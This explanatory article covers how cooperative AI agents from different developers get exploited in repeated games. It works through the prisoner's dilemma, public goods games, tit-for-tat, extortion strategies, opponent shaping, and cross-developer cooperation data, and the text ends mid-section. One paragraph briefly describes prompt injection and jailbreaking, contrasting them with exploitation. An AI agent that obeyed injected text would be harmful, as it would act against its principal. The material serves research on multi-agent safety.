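# How Cooperative AI Agents Are Exploited in Games with Agents from Other Developers

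## What it means for a cooperative agent to be exploited

An AI agent that cooperates can lose out when the agents around it do not. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents split a restaurant bill equally for ten rounds, each choosing a cheap or an expensive dish. One agent ran on Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and four on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Llama agent's average payoff was 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62 each. The Llama agent could have guaranteed itself 2.00 a round by always ordering the expensive dish.

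A cooperative agent is exploited when a co-player gains from its cooperative or trusting act and the agent ends up worse off than a stated baseline, such as the payoff of 2.00 it could have secured alone. Without a baseline, "exploited" means little more than that another player did better.

### Agents, principals and why they now meet

A language-model agent combines a model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with instructions, tools and permissions that let it carry out work, as Exame's *Uma IA pode falar com a outra?* (2026) explains. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are consumer agents of this kind. Parvez (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that they can access a user's emails, logins and calendar. An agent's model origin is the developer that trained its model, which may not be the company that runs the agent.

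Until recently, AI agents mostly dealt with web pages built for people, but common standards now let them deal with each other. Google created one such standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), in 2025 so that agents from different vendors could find one another, exchange messages and transact. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and some already used it in supply chains, financial services and insurance. In August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, whose backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

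A second standard, from Meta and the customer-service company Sierra, covers personal agents that approach businesses. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra’s Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* describes a live demonstration in which Muse dealt with the mortgage lender Rocket's agent and obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive. The standard lets a company send a visiting agent to its own agent when a task needs conversation, and The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* gives the example of a warranty claim. Communication between agents is still at an early stage. Exame describes a pilot between the distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods, and quotes an OpenAI engineer who said on 1 December 2026 that the company was not actively working on letting Dots talk to each other.

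A warranty claim is an example of what game theorists call a mixed-motive game. The customer and the company would both rather settle quickly than quarrel, but they disagree about how much the company should pay. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* contrasts such cases with fully cooperative ones, where whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the rest, and fully competitive ones, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. It also explains that although developers could simply build friendly agents, they have financial reasons to make their agents strategic and hard to exploit as well. Being friendly does not protect an agent from exploitation by one that is built differently.

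### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

Much of the research uses one very small mixed-motive game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses the usual payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
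| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. A player is exploited when it cooperates and the other defects. The defector then gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting.

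When a game is repeated, a player that defects can lose the other player's future cooperation. Over ten rounds, two steady cooperators earn 30 each. An unconditional cooperator, which cooperates whatever the other player does, earns nothing against a player that always defects, while the defector earns 50. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against the same defector, it loses the first round, defects from then on, and finishes with 9. The defector still comes out ahead with 14, but it would have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. A reciprocator is an agent that cooperates with those that cooperate and stops when they do not, and tit-for-tat is the simplest example.

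A known last round complicates this because nobody can punish a defection in it. In a ten-round game, a purely self-interested player therefore defects in round ten. Defecting in round nine then puts no future cooperation at risk, so the player defects there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People do not fully play this way. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human experiments in which about 37 per cent of players cooperate in a single-round game, and 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate in the last round of a repeated game.

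The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In the version that Shi and colleagues used, five players start with 5 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally among all five, so each token contributed returns 0.30 to every player, including the one who contributed it. Each player ends with 7.50 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 5.00 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes all 5 tokens and the other four contribute none, the contributor ends with 1.50 and the others with 6.50 each.

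With one free-rider among four full contributors, the free-rider gets 11.00 and the contributors get 6.00 each, which is still more than the 5.00 that any player can guarantee by keeping their tokens. With a second free-rider, the three remaining contributors get only 4.50 each. Whether the contributors count as exploited depends on the baseline, and an observer who looked only at the gap between players would treat both cases the same. Free-riding is also harder to punish in the group game, because a contributor can do so only by giving less, which hurts the other contributors too. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms meant to sustain cooperation, found that language models other than Google's Gemini free-rode at rates of 50 per cent or more in a first round, before any player had a record.

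### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play a model plays copies of itself, and in cross-play it plays other models. Self-play is easy to run, but it doesn't test whether a model can be exploited by other models.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always cooperates earns 3 a round against its copy, the best joint result the game allows. A tester who ran it only against copies would rate it highly, even though it earns 0 a round against a defector. More generally, the average gap between players can't reveal exploitation in self-play. When one model fills every seat of a symmetric game, each seat earns the same on average over many games, so the gap is zero whatever the model is like. One copy may take advantage of another in a particular round, but over many games it is the victim just as often. Llama agents got a similarly high self-play score in the bill-splitting game, where five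 of them together averaged 2.99 out of a possible 3.00. This was the best self-play score of the three models that Shi and colleagues tested, while groups made up only of Claude agents or only of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.00.

Copies also agree too easily. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that two copies of one model tend to settle on the same action, which raises their joint payoff in games that reward matching. Some of the cooperation in self-play may therefore come from two identical systems making the same choice, with no skill at handling a partner involved. (Where a game rewards players for choosing differently, the same habit hurts them.)

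A model's win rate can depend heavily on its opponents. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on hidden-role games such as Werewolf, in which a secret minority tries to mislead the majority. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of its games against other models but 37 per cent against copies of itself, presumably because GPT-5-mini villagers are harder to fool than most.

An unfamiliar partner, such as one from another developer, puts a cooperative agent at risk when the payoffs reward taking advantage of that agent. When all the players want the same thing, agents often do well with unfamiliar partners. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language-model agents in pure coordination games kept up their performance with partners they had never met. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini in Hanabi, a card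 game that the whole team wins or loses together, and found some evidence that the mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play results.

Few tests cover that combination. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complained in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Part of the reason is the number of pairs to test. The 25 models in Affonso's study make 300 pairs, and the design allowed five trials per pair in each game.

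### Cooperating, believing and sharing

An agent described as "trusting" or "nice" may be disposed to cooperate, to believe others or to share information. It cooperates when it takes the action that helps the others but leaves itself worse off. It believes others when it acts on what they say, and it is credulous if it ignores their reasons to mislead. It shares when it passes on what it knows, and it leaks if its principal needs that information kept from the other side. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists altruism, skill at judging who is trustworthy, the ability to share or protect private information, and exploitability as separate properties, though the foundation warns that many properties on its list are interconnected.

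An agent can be exploited even if it isn't generous. Suppose an agent buying a used car wants only the lowest price. If it believes the seller's unsupported story about a rival bidder, it overpays out of credulity. If it reveals that its principal would pay up to $10,000 (the principal's reservation price, or the worst price he or she would still accept), the seller can ask for $10,000 without lying. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, cooperates readily but responds only to moves, so it is unaffected by cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody.

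Some evidence suggests that cooperativeness and bargaining behavior are separate dispositions in real models as well. In Affonso's data, the share that models demanded for themselves when bargaining against other models stayed between 0.32 and 0.51, however often those models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. The two are not completely separate, since Anthropic's models, the most cooperative in the study, also demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones in one bargaining game. But a high cooperation rate is a weak guide to how an agent will bargain.

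This matters for remedies because an agent that learns to stop cooperating after a betrayal will still leak its principal's reservation price. A bad result also does not show which disposition caused it. The Llama agent may have lost because it tends to order the cheap dish anyway, or because it believed the Claude agents when they said they would order it, and its earnings would be the same either way.

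### Losing, being hacked and failing to coordinate

An agent can do badly for reasons unrelated to cooperation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, and in some runs the company gave part of the group a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku appears to have been the weaker bargainer, and nothing in the account shows that its generosity or trust caused the difference. Anthropic trained both models, so the difference did not come from the agents having different developers. The people Haiku represented did not notice their disadvantage, which suggests that a principal's satisfaction is a poor way to detect either weak bargaining or exploitation.

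Hacking is also different from exploitation. Anthropic names two forms of hacking as risks for markets of agents: jailbreaking, which gets an agent to reveal what it should not, and prompt injection, which plants hidden text that makes an agent act against its principal's wishes. In both, the attacker gets around the agent's instructions. An exploited cooperator is following its instructions, and the co-player has made a move that the rules allow. Security measures therefore help much more against hacking than against exploitation. A2A's signed "agent cards" let an agent check cryptographically whom it is dealing with, but a correctly identified counterpart can still announce one thing and do another. The two problems are harder to tell apart when an agent gives up a secret. A useful test is whether the agent obeyed the other side's message as a command, which is hacking, or only weighed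 it badly as information.

Nobody gains from a failure to coordinate, so it is not exploitation. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though both had the goal of letting the vehicle through. GPT-3.5 without this training failed in 2 of 40. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma results from selfish incentives, but it has no winner either, so a count of "cooperation failures" that includes it will overstate exploitation.

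### What a model's origin covers

There is some evidence that a result like the bill-splitting one reflects differences between companies. Across 25 models from seven developers, Affonso found that the developer's identity explained more of the variation in cooperation than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Affonso concludes that these differences come mainly from the training pipeline. That is plausible, but the developer's identity combines the effects of the text a model learned from, the methods that then shaped its behaviour, and product decisions such as how small and cheap to make a particular version.

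Models from the same developer can differ widely in how often they cooperate. In Affonso's games, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3 per cent of its moves and its later GPT-5 Nano in 1.5 per cent. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Whoever deploys the agent writes these, and that is often a different company from the one that trained the model.

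To find a cause, a researcher has to change one factor and hold the others fixed. The driving experiment did this by starting both drivers as the same model and varying only their training examples. Comparisons between Llama and Claude can't isolate a cause this way, because outsiders can't give one company's model the other's training. They show only that particular versions fared differently under particular prompts. The drop from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano is a reason to retest when the next version comes out.

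## What game theory says about exploitation and how to measure it

### Three ways to measure a loss

How badly the Llama agent did in the bill-splitting game depends on what its earnings are compared with. It earned 2.60 less per round than the Claude agents (the payoff gap), 2.97 less than Llama agents earned by cooperating with each other, and 1.98 less than the safe payoff, the most it could guarantee itself.

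The three measures roughly agree in that game, but they disagree in others. The safe payoff has the most exact definition. *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) calls it the security level, or maximin value. It is the highest payoff an agent can guarantee itself, whatever the other agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent secures it by always defecting, so the safe payoff over ten rounds is 10, compared with 30 for mutual cooperation.

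The table applies the three measures to some ten-round matches, from the point of view of the player named first.

| Match | Own total | Other's total | Payoff gap | Loss against mutual cooperation | Loss against safe payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator v. constant defector | 0 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat v. constant defector | 9 | 14 | 5 | 21 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat v. player that defects only in round ten | 27 | 32 | 5 | 3 | −17 |
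| Constant defector v. constant defector | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The payoff gap is 5 in both tit-for-tat matches, although the tit-for-tat player earns three times as much in one as in the other. Against the last-round defector, it scores 17 points above its safe payoff. That result counts as exploitation only if the baseline is mutual cooperation, and even then the loss is only 3 points.

A payoff gap can also hide a loss that everyone shares. Shi and colleagues ran a game in which agents choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. In one seating, a lone Llama agent lost 0.35 a round but finished 1.22 ahead of the average Claude agent, because the Claude agents lost more.

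Self-play is an awkward baseline because its payoff depends on the model. A constant defector earns 10 against its own copy, so by that standard it loses nothing when it earns 10 against another defector. *CoopEval* avoids this problem by showing models' payoffs relative to two fixed reference points, the payoff from mutual cooperation and the payoff at the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium payoff equals the safe payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in every game.

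Researchers who design learning algorithms have long kept such standards separate. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) uses three: an algorithm should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen set of opponents, earn close to its safe payoff against any opponent, and reach an efficient outcome against a copy of itself. An unconditional cooperator meets the self-play standard but fails the safety standard, while a constant defector does the reverse. Tit-for-tat comes within a point of meeting both.

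Game theorists use "exploitability" in a narrower sense. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the amount a player could gain by switching to its best reply while the others keep their strategies, averaged over the players. Over ten rounds, two unconditional cooperators have an exploitability of 20, since either could earn 50 instead of 30. Two tit-for-tat players have an exploitability of 2, and two constant defectors have 0, although they earn far less than the other pairs. In a mixed-motive game, exploitability measures the incentive to deviate rather than the victim's loss.

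Another option is to count moves. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in mixed-motive games, includes an "exploit rate", which is how often a model takes advantage of a partner's cooperative move, for example by defecting against it. This can pick up behaviour that total payoffs don't show, but it also counts some retaliation as exploitation. If a partner defects once and then returns to cooperation, a tit-for-tat player retaliates in the round when the partner is cooperating again.

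### Why reciprocity limits the loss

A defector can exploit a tit-for-tat player only once without having to return the gain. To do it again, the defector must first get that player to cooperate, which requires cooperating while the player is still retaliating. In that round, the tit-for-tat player gets the same 5 points the defector gained earlier.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, turned this into a theorem. It gives the condition under which an opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead available in a single round, even if the opponent is infinitely patient and knows exactly what the tit-for-tat player will do. The condition amounts to each action having a fixed score, so that a player's lead in a round is the score of its own action minus the score of the other player's. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting scores 5 and cooperating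 scores 0. Because tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last action, each score that counts for the opponent in one round counts against it in the next. All the scores cancel except those of the opponent's final action and the tit-for-tat player's opening one, so the lead can't exceed 5 however long the game lasts.

The same reasoning caps the tit-for-tat player's total loss relative to the safe payoff at 1 point. In each round where it earns 0, it earns one point less than the safe payoff, but after the first such round, it must earn 5 in some round before it can earn 0 again. Its loss relative to mutual cooperation has no such cap, and against a constant defector it reaches 21 points in ten rounds and 201 in a hundred.

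*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) points out that tit-for-tat also never finishes ahead of its opponent, because it defects only in response to a defection. A tester who ranked agents by matches won would rate it poorly, although it earns a lot in total against partners who cooperate.

The theorem covers every symmetric game with two players and two actions, as well as some larger ones, including standard two-player public goods games. With three actions it can fail. Duersch and his co-authors give an example in which the opponent cycles through the actions, falling 1 point behind in each of two rounds and gaining 10 in the third. Because the tit-for-tat player keeps copying the opponent's last move, the opponent can repeat this for as long as the game lasts. Real negotiations have many more than two possible moves, so tit-for-tat does not protect against exploitation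 in general.

### Known endings and reputation

The best anyone can do against a known tit-for-tat player in ten rounds is to cooperate for nine and defect in the last, when the other player can no longer retaliate, as in the 27 to 32 match. Backward induction rules out cooperation in every round. But it requires that both players know which round is last, and that each is certain the other is purely self-interested, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without end.

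Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) relaxed that requirement very slightly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose Bob is self-interested, but Ann thinks there is a small chance, q, that he can only play tit-for-tat. If Bob defects before Ann does, she learns that he is not the tit-for-tat type, and both defect from then on. If he keeps imitating tit-for-tat, Ann has a reason to go on cooperating. Defecting gains Bob at most one good round, while the value of pretending grows with the number of rounds left, so he keeps pretending when enough rounds remain.

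Kreps and his co-authors also worked out how many rounds are enough. The payoffs are scaled so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, with a as the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and b as the payoff for cooperating against a defector. Bob imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. With the usual payoffs, a is 2 and b is −0.5, so a 10 per cent chance (q = 0.1) gives 62 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, Bob would behave like a reciprocator for more than 900. Kreps and his co-authors acknowledge that the bound is loose, so it doesn't rule out cooperation in much shorter games.

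Bob keeps up the act even if Ann knows he is self-interested, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. She plays along because it benefits her too. Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model on people in a laboratory and judged it a good predictor of how they played.

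Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations evolving in games with a known end. He found that cooperation could flourish for long periods, but defectors eventually exploited it out of existence.

Experiments on language models often create this situation. Affonso told each model that it would play ten rounds and which round it was in. A model that defects in round ten may cooperate steadily in a business relationship with no fixed end. A high cooperation rate over the ten rounds may also come from a model that plans to defect in the last one.

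### What forgiveness costs

Retaliation lowers payoffs when players make mistakes. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes the computer tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod found that successful strategies were nice (they never defected first), retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Tit-for-tat won, but if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and their payoffs keep alternating between 5 and 0. Each then averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

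A more forgiving version, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes cooperates after a defection and so ends the cycle of retaliation. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* names it as the champion that followed tit-for-tat in this line of research. Because it keeps forgiving, its losses to a constant defector are not capped. If it forgives one defection in three, it earns 6 points on average over ten rounds against a constant defector, which earns 26. That is 4 points below its safe payoff. Over a hundred rounds it finishes 34 points below, while tit-for-tat would lose only one point.

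If an agent forgives too often, an opponent can gain by defecting every other round. Let g be the chance that the agent forgives a defection. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 in one round and 3g on average in the next, or (5 + 3g)/2 a round. Steady cooperation earns it 3 a round. Alternating therefore earns more once g exceeds one third, and the opponent can keep exploiting the agent indefinitely.

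### Extortion

An opponent can take more than its share without abandoning cooperation. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that fix the ratio between the two players' gains, whatever the other player does. One of their examples gives the extortioner three times its partner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1. It needs to remember only the last round:

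| Last round | Extortioner's points above 1 | Partner's points above 1 | Extortioner's minus three times partner's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each chance in the last column is the number in the fourth column divided by 26, added to 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated or to 0 if it has just defected. The extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so the amounts added must average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means that the extortioner gains exactly three times as much as its partner. This argument doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so the partner can't change the ratio. Press and Dyson derived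 the result using determinants, which is why the literature calls these zero-determinant strategies. They also proved that a longer memory gives the partner no advantage.

The partner does control the size of both gains. If it always cooperates, it earns about 1.91 a round and the extortioner about 3.73. If it cooperates less, both earn less. A partner that adjusts its play only to raise its own score therefore tends to drift towards full cooperation, and in numerical trials Press and Dyson found no case in which the partner got stuck before reaching that point. The extortioner can raise the ratio only so far, since a higher ratio pushes the partner's score towards 1 and removes its reason to cooperate.

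The extorted partner earns 1.09 less per round than under mutual cooperation, but 0.91 more than its safe payoff. Tests that check only whether an agent earns at least its safe payoff would therefore miss extortion. If the extortioner's strategy never changed, an agent that cared only about its own earnings would be right to accept the extortion.

### Which opponents resist

A tit-for-tat player avoids the unequal split because its strategy forces equal scores in the long run. Press and Dyson show that tit-for-tat is the fair special case of the same family, with a ratio of one. Equal scores are compatible with a three-to-one ratio of gains only if both gains are zero, so the pair ends in mutual defection and each player gets only the safe payoff of 1. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found tit-for-tat an efficient defence against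 extortion when the players move in turn.

A player that sees its opponent as a decision-maker can refuse to give in to extortion, in the hope of better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if the extortioner is watching and can change its strategy, not if it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it.

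People do refuse to cooperate with extortioners, even when refusing lowers their own earnings. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski's (2014) *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what they were playing. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning that they never earned more than their partner in the long run. The extortionate programs out-earned their human partners but made only €0.19 to €0.21 a round, against roughly €0.24 for the generous ones, so a company that chose among these programs by payoff gap would have picked the ones that earned it the least. People cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with extortioners and in 68 per cent with generous programs. Cooperating 10 per cent less often cost a student about 1 cent a round and cost the strongly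 extortionate program about 3 cents.

Whether extortion succeeds depends on the conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew that they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the mutual cooperation payoff. A plausible explanation is that people see no point in punishing a program if they don't expect it to change its strategy. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people also try extortion themselves, but that it succeeds only in games where it forms part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

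### Shaping an agent that learns

Press and Dyson assumed a partner that gradually improves its own score. Many AI systems learn this way, and a co-player can take advantage of that learning. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* gives an example. Two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If the Stravinsky lover never goes to Bach, a friend who learns by trial and error is never rewarded for choosing Bach, and learns to choose Stravinsky. Researchers call this opponent shaping. A shaper looks for the best reply to how its opponent learns, while an ordinary player looks for the best reply to what its opponent currently does.

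According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the 2018 algorithm LOLA could discover tit-for-tat, but it needed a mathematical model of its opponent and looked only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed both restrictions with an algorithm called M-FOS, which treats each repeated game as a single move in a larger game. The opponent updates its strategy after every repeated game, and M-FOS chooses its next strategy to maximise its total payoff over the whole series.

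The prisoner's dilemma here is scored in years of prison, so mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection pays −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its victim gets −3. Against a naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. The learner could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. In the long run, no fixed extortion strategy can push a partner below −2 if the partner replies well, but M-FOS did so because the learner improves in small steps and is always slightly behind. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection. Against an opponent that could see its next strategy and calculate a near-perfect reply, M-FOS settled on something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

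*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed that language models can do this to each other. The experiment used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model. When both copies learned naively, they ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 a round each. When one copy was a shaper, it earned 3.96 a round and the other earned 0.10. The shaper's own cooperation fell sharply, levelled off for long enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly declined. Shapers cut their cooperation faster against opponents that started out more cooperative. The test was limited because the model was tiny and its only moves were single words or letters, with no conversation.

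In that experiment the victim's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, changed between games. An agent whose developer freezes its weights before release avoids this form of shaping, but it can still adapt to what happens within an interaction. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether that is enough to make an agent vulnerable. They trained a small model against many random strategies until it could work out, during a single game, how its opponent played and how best to respond. Then they froze it and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. Skill at reading an opponent can thus expose an agent to extortion, because an opponent can steer an agent that reliably adapts. (Training two extortioners against each other led them to cooperate, a result that some developers of training methods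 now build on.)

The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests defending agents by training them against shapers, or by having them detect extortion and then retaliate, stop dealing with the extortioner, or report it to an enforcement body. Hilbe's students punished the extortionate programs, but the learning algorithms that faced M-FOS, except possibly M-FOS itself, didn't punish it in that way. If the best defence is a more powerful learner, the side with more computing power will have the advantage.

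### From strategies to trained models

All these results start from a stated strategy or learning rule, but a language model doesn't come with one. Its developer trained it on text and feedback, and nobody specified how likely it is to cooperate after a betrayal. We also can't identify its strategy by assuming that a capable model plays the best one, because there may be no best strategy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

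Researchers therefore have to infer a model's disposition from its play. Affonso's study included fixed opponents so that every model would face the same behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) set language models against 240 classical strategies. The models performed about as well as the best of those strategies, and they were nice, easily provoked and generous. That description suggests they would lose little to a constant defector, but "generous" can describe very different agents. In a long game with the usual payoffs, an opponent does best to cooperate with a model that forgives one defection in ten, but to exploit one that forgives half of them.

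## Repeated games between models from different developers

The simplest thing to infer from a model's play is how often it cooperates. Affonso had the 25 models play 38 games, ten of which were cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a bill-splitting game, a crowded-bar game and a game with a shared resource that collapses if the players take too much. A model's cooperation rate is the share of its moves that were cooperative, averaged over the ten games and all its opponents. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, and the prompt gave the rules and the history of play but did not give the model a goal or a principal to act for.

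Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in skill. They all succeeded 62 to 85 per cent of the time in games that reward coordination, so a low cooperation rate probably doesn't mean that a model misunderstood the game.

### How much the developer explains

Affonso found the developer to be the best predictor of a model's cooperation, but the developers' averages hide wide ranges.

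| Developer | Models | Average cooperation rate (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2 | 39.3 to 71.5 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3 | 1.5 to 53.7 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2 | 8.3 to 56.8 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8 | 31.0 to 36.6 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5 | – |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9 | – |

Three of the seven developers have only one model each, so their results can't be used to separate the effect of the developer from that of the model. OpenAI and Google differ by 4 points on average, while the models within each company differ by about 50. If each model's published rate counts as one observation, the developer accounts for a little over a third of the variance among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Without Anthropic's six models, it accounts for about 2 per cent. The claim that a model's developer predicts its cooperation therefore depends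 mostly on Anthropic's models being more cooperative than the rest.

The reasoning that the models wrote while choosing their moves shows a similar pattern. Affonso found that the distance between the reasoning of models from different developers was 1.33 times the distance between models from the same developer, but the ratio fell to 1.0 when Anthropic's models were excluded.

Even Anthropic's lead is partly a result of the study's design. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and a set of scripted opponents, five times per pairing in each game. Nine frontier models, including Anthropic's four larger ones, played only the scripted opponents, once per opponent in each game. The study therefore observed only 120 of the 300 possible pairs of models. No two frontier models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played each other.

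Some of the gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from whom they played, because most of the models respond to what their opponents do. Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku's only 50 per cent. If Opus had met as many defections as Haiku and responded to each move as it usually does, it would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of its moves, compared with 37 per cent for Haiku, and the gap would have shrunk from 32 points to 12. That correction is probably too large. Opponents scripted to reciprocate cooperate more with a player that cooperates, so Opus's own cooperation led to some of theirs.

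### Changes from one version to the next

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell steadily across OpenAI's generations and rose across Google's. The pattern is less regular when the models are sorted by product line, which also keeps the type of opponent the same within each line.

| Product line | Cooperation rate by version (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3; GPT-4.1: 38.5; GPT-5: 6.3 |
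| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1; GPT-5: 1.5 |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3; Gemini 2.5: 28.5; Gemini 3: 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2; Gemini 3.1: 35.7 |

The fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models is large and consistent. Cooperation in its larger models dropped and then mostly recovered within one version number. Google's rise reversed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso had only about 60 matches for each, but their confidence intervals do not overlap. The evidence suggests that a new version can change a model's cooperation by 20 points or more in either direction, but it doesn't establish a trend for either company.

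The paper also overstates its warning that companies upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The 33-fold change is a fall in cooperation, and it applies to GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Mini defects in about 94 per cent of its moves, compared with about 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini, so defection roughly doubles. That is still a drastic change for a partner that relied on the older model's cooperation.

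### What a model does after a defection

Affonso reports how often a model cooperates just after its opponent cooperated and how often it does so just after its opponent defected. These rates are more useful than an overall cooperation rate for judging whether a model can be exploited, because they show how it responds to defection.

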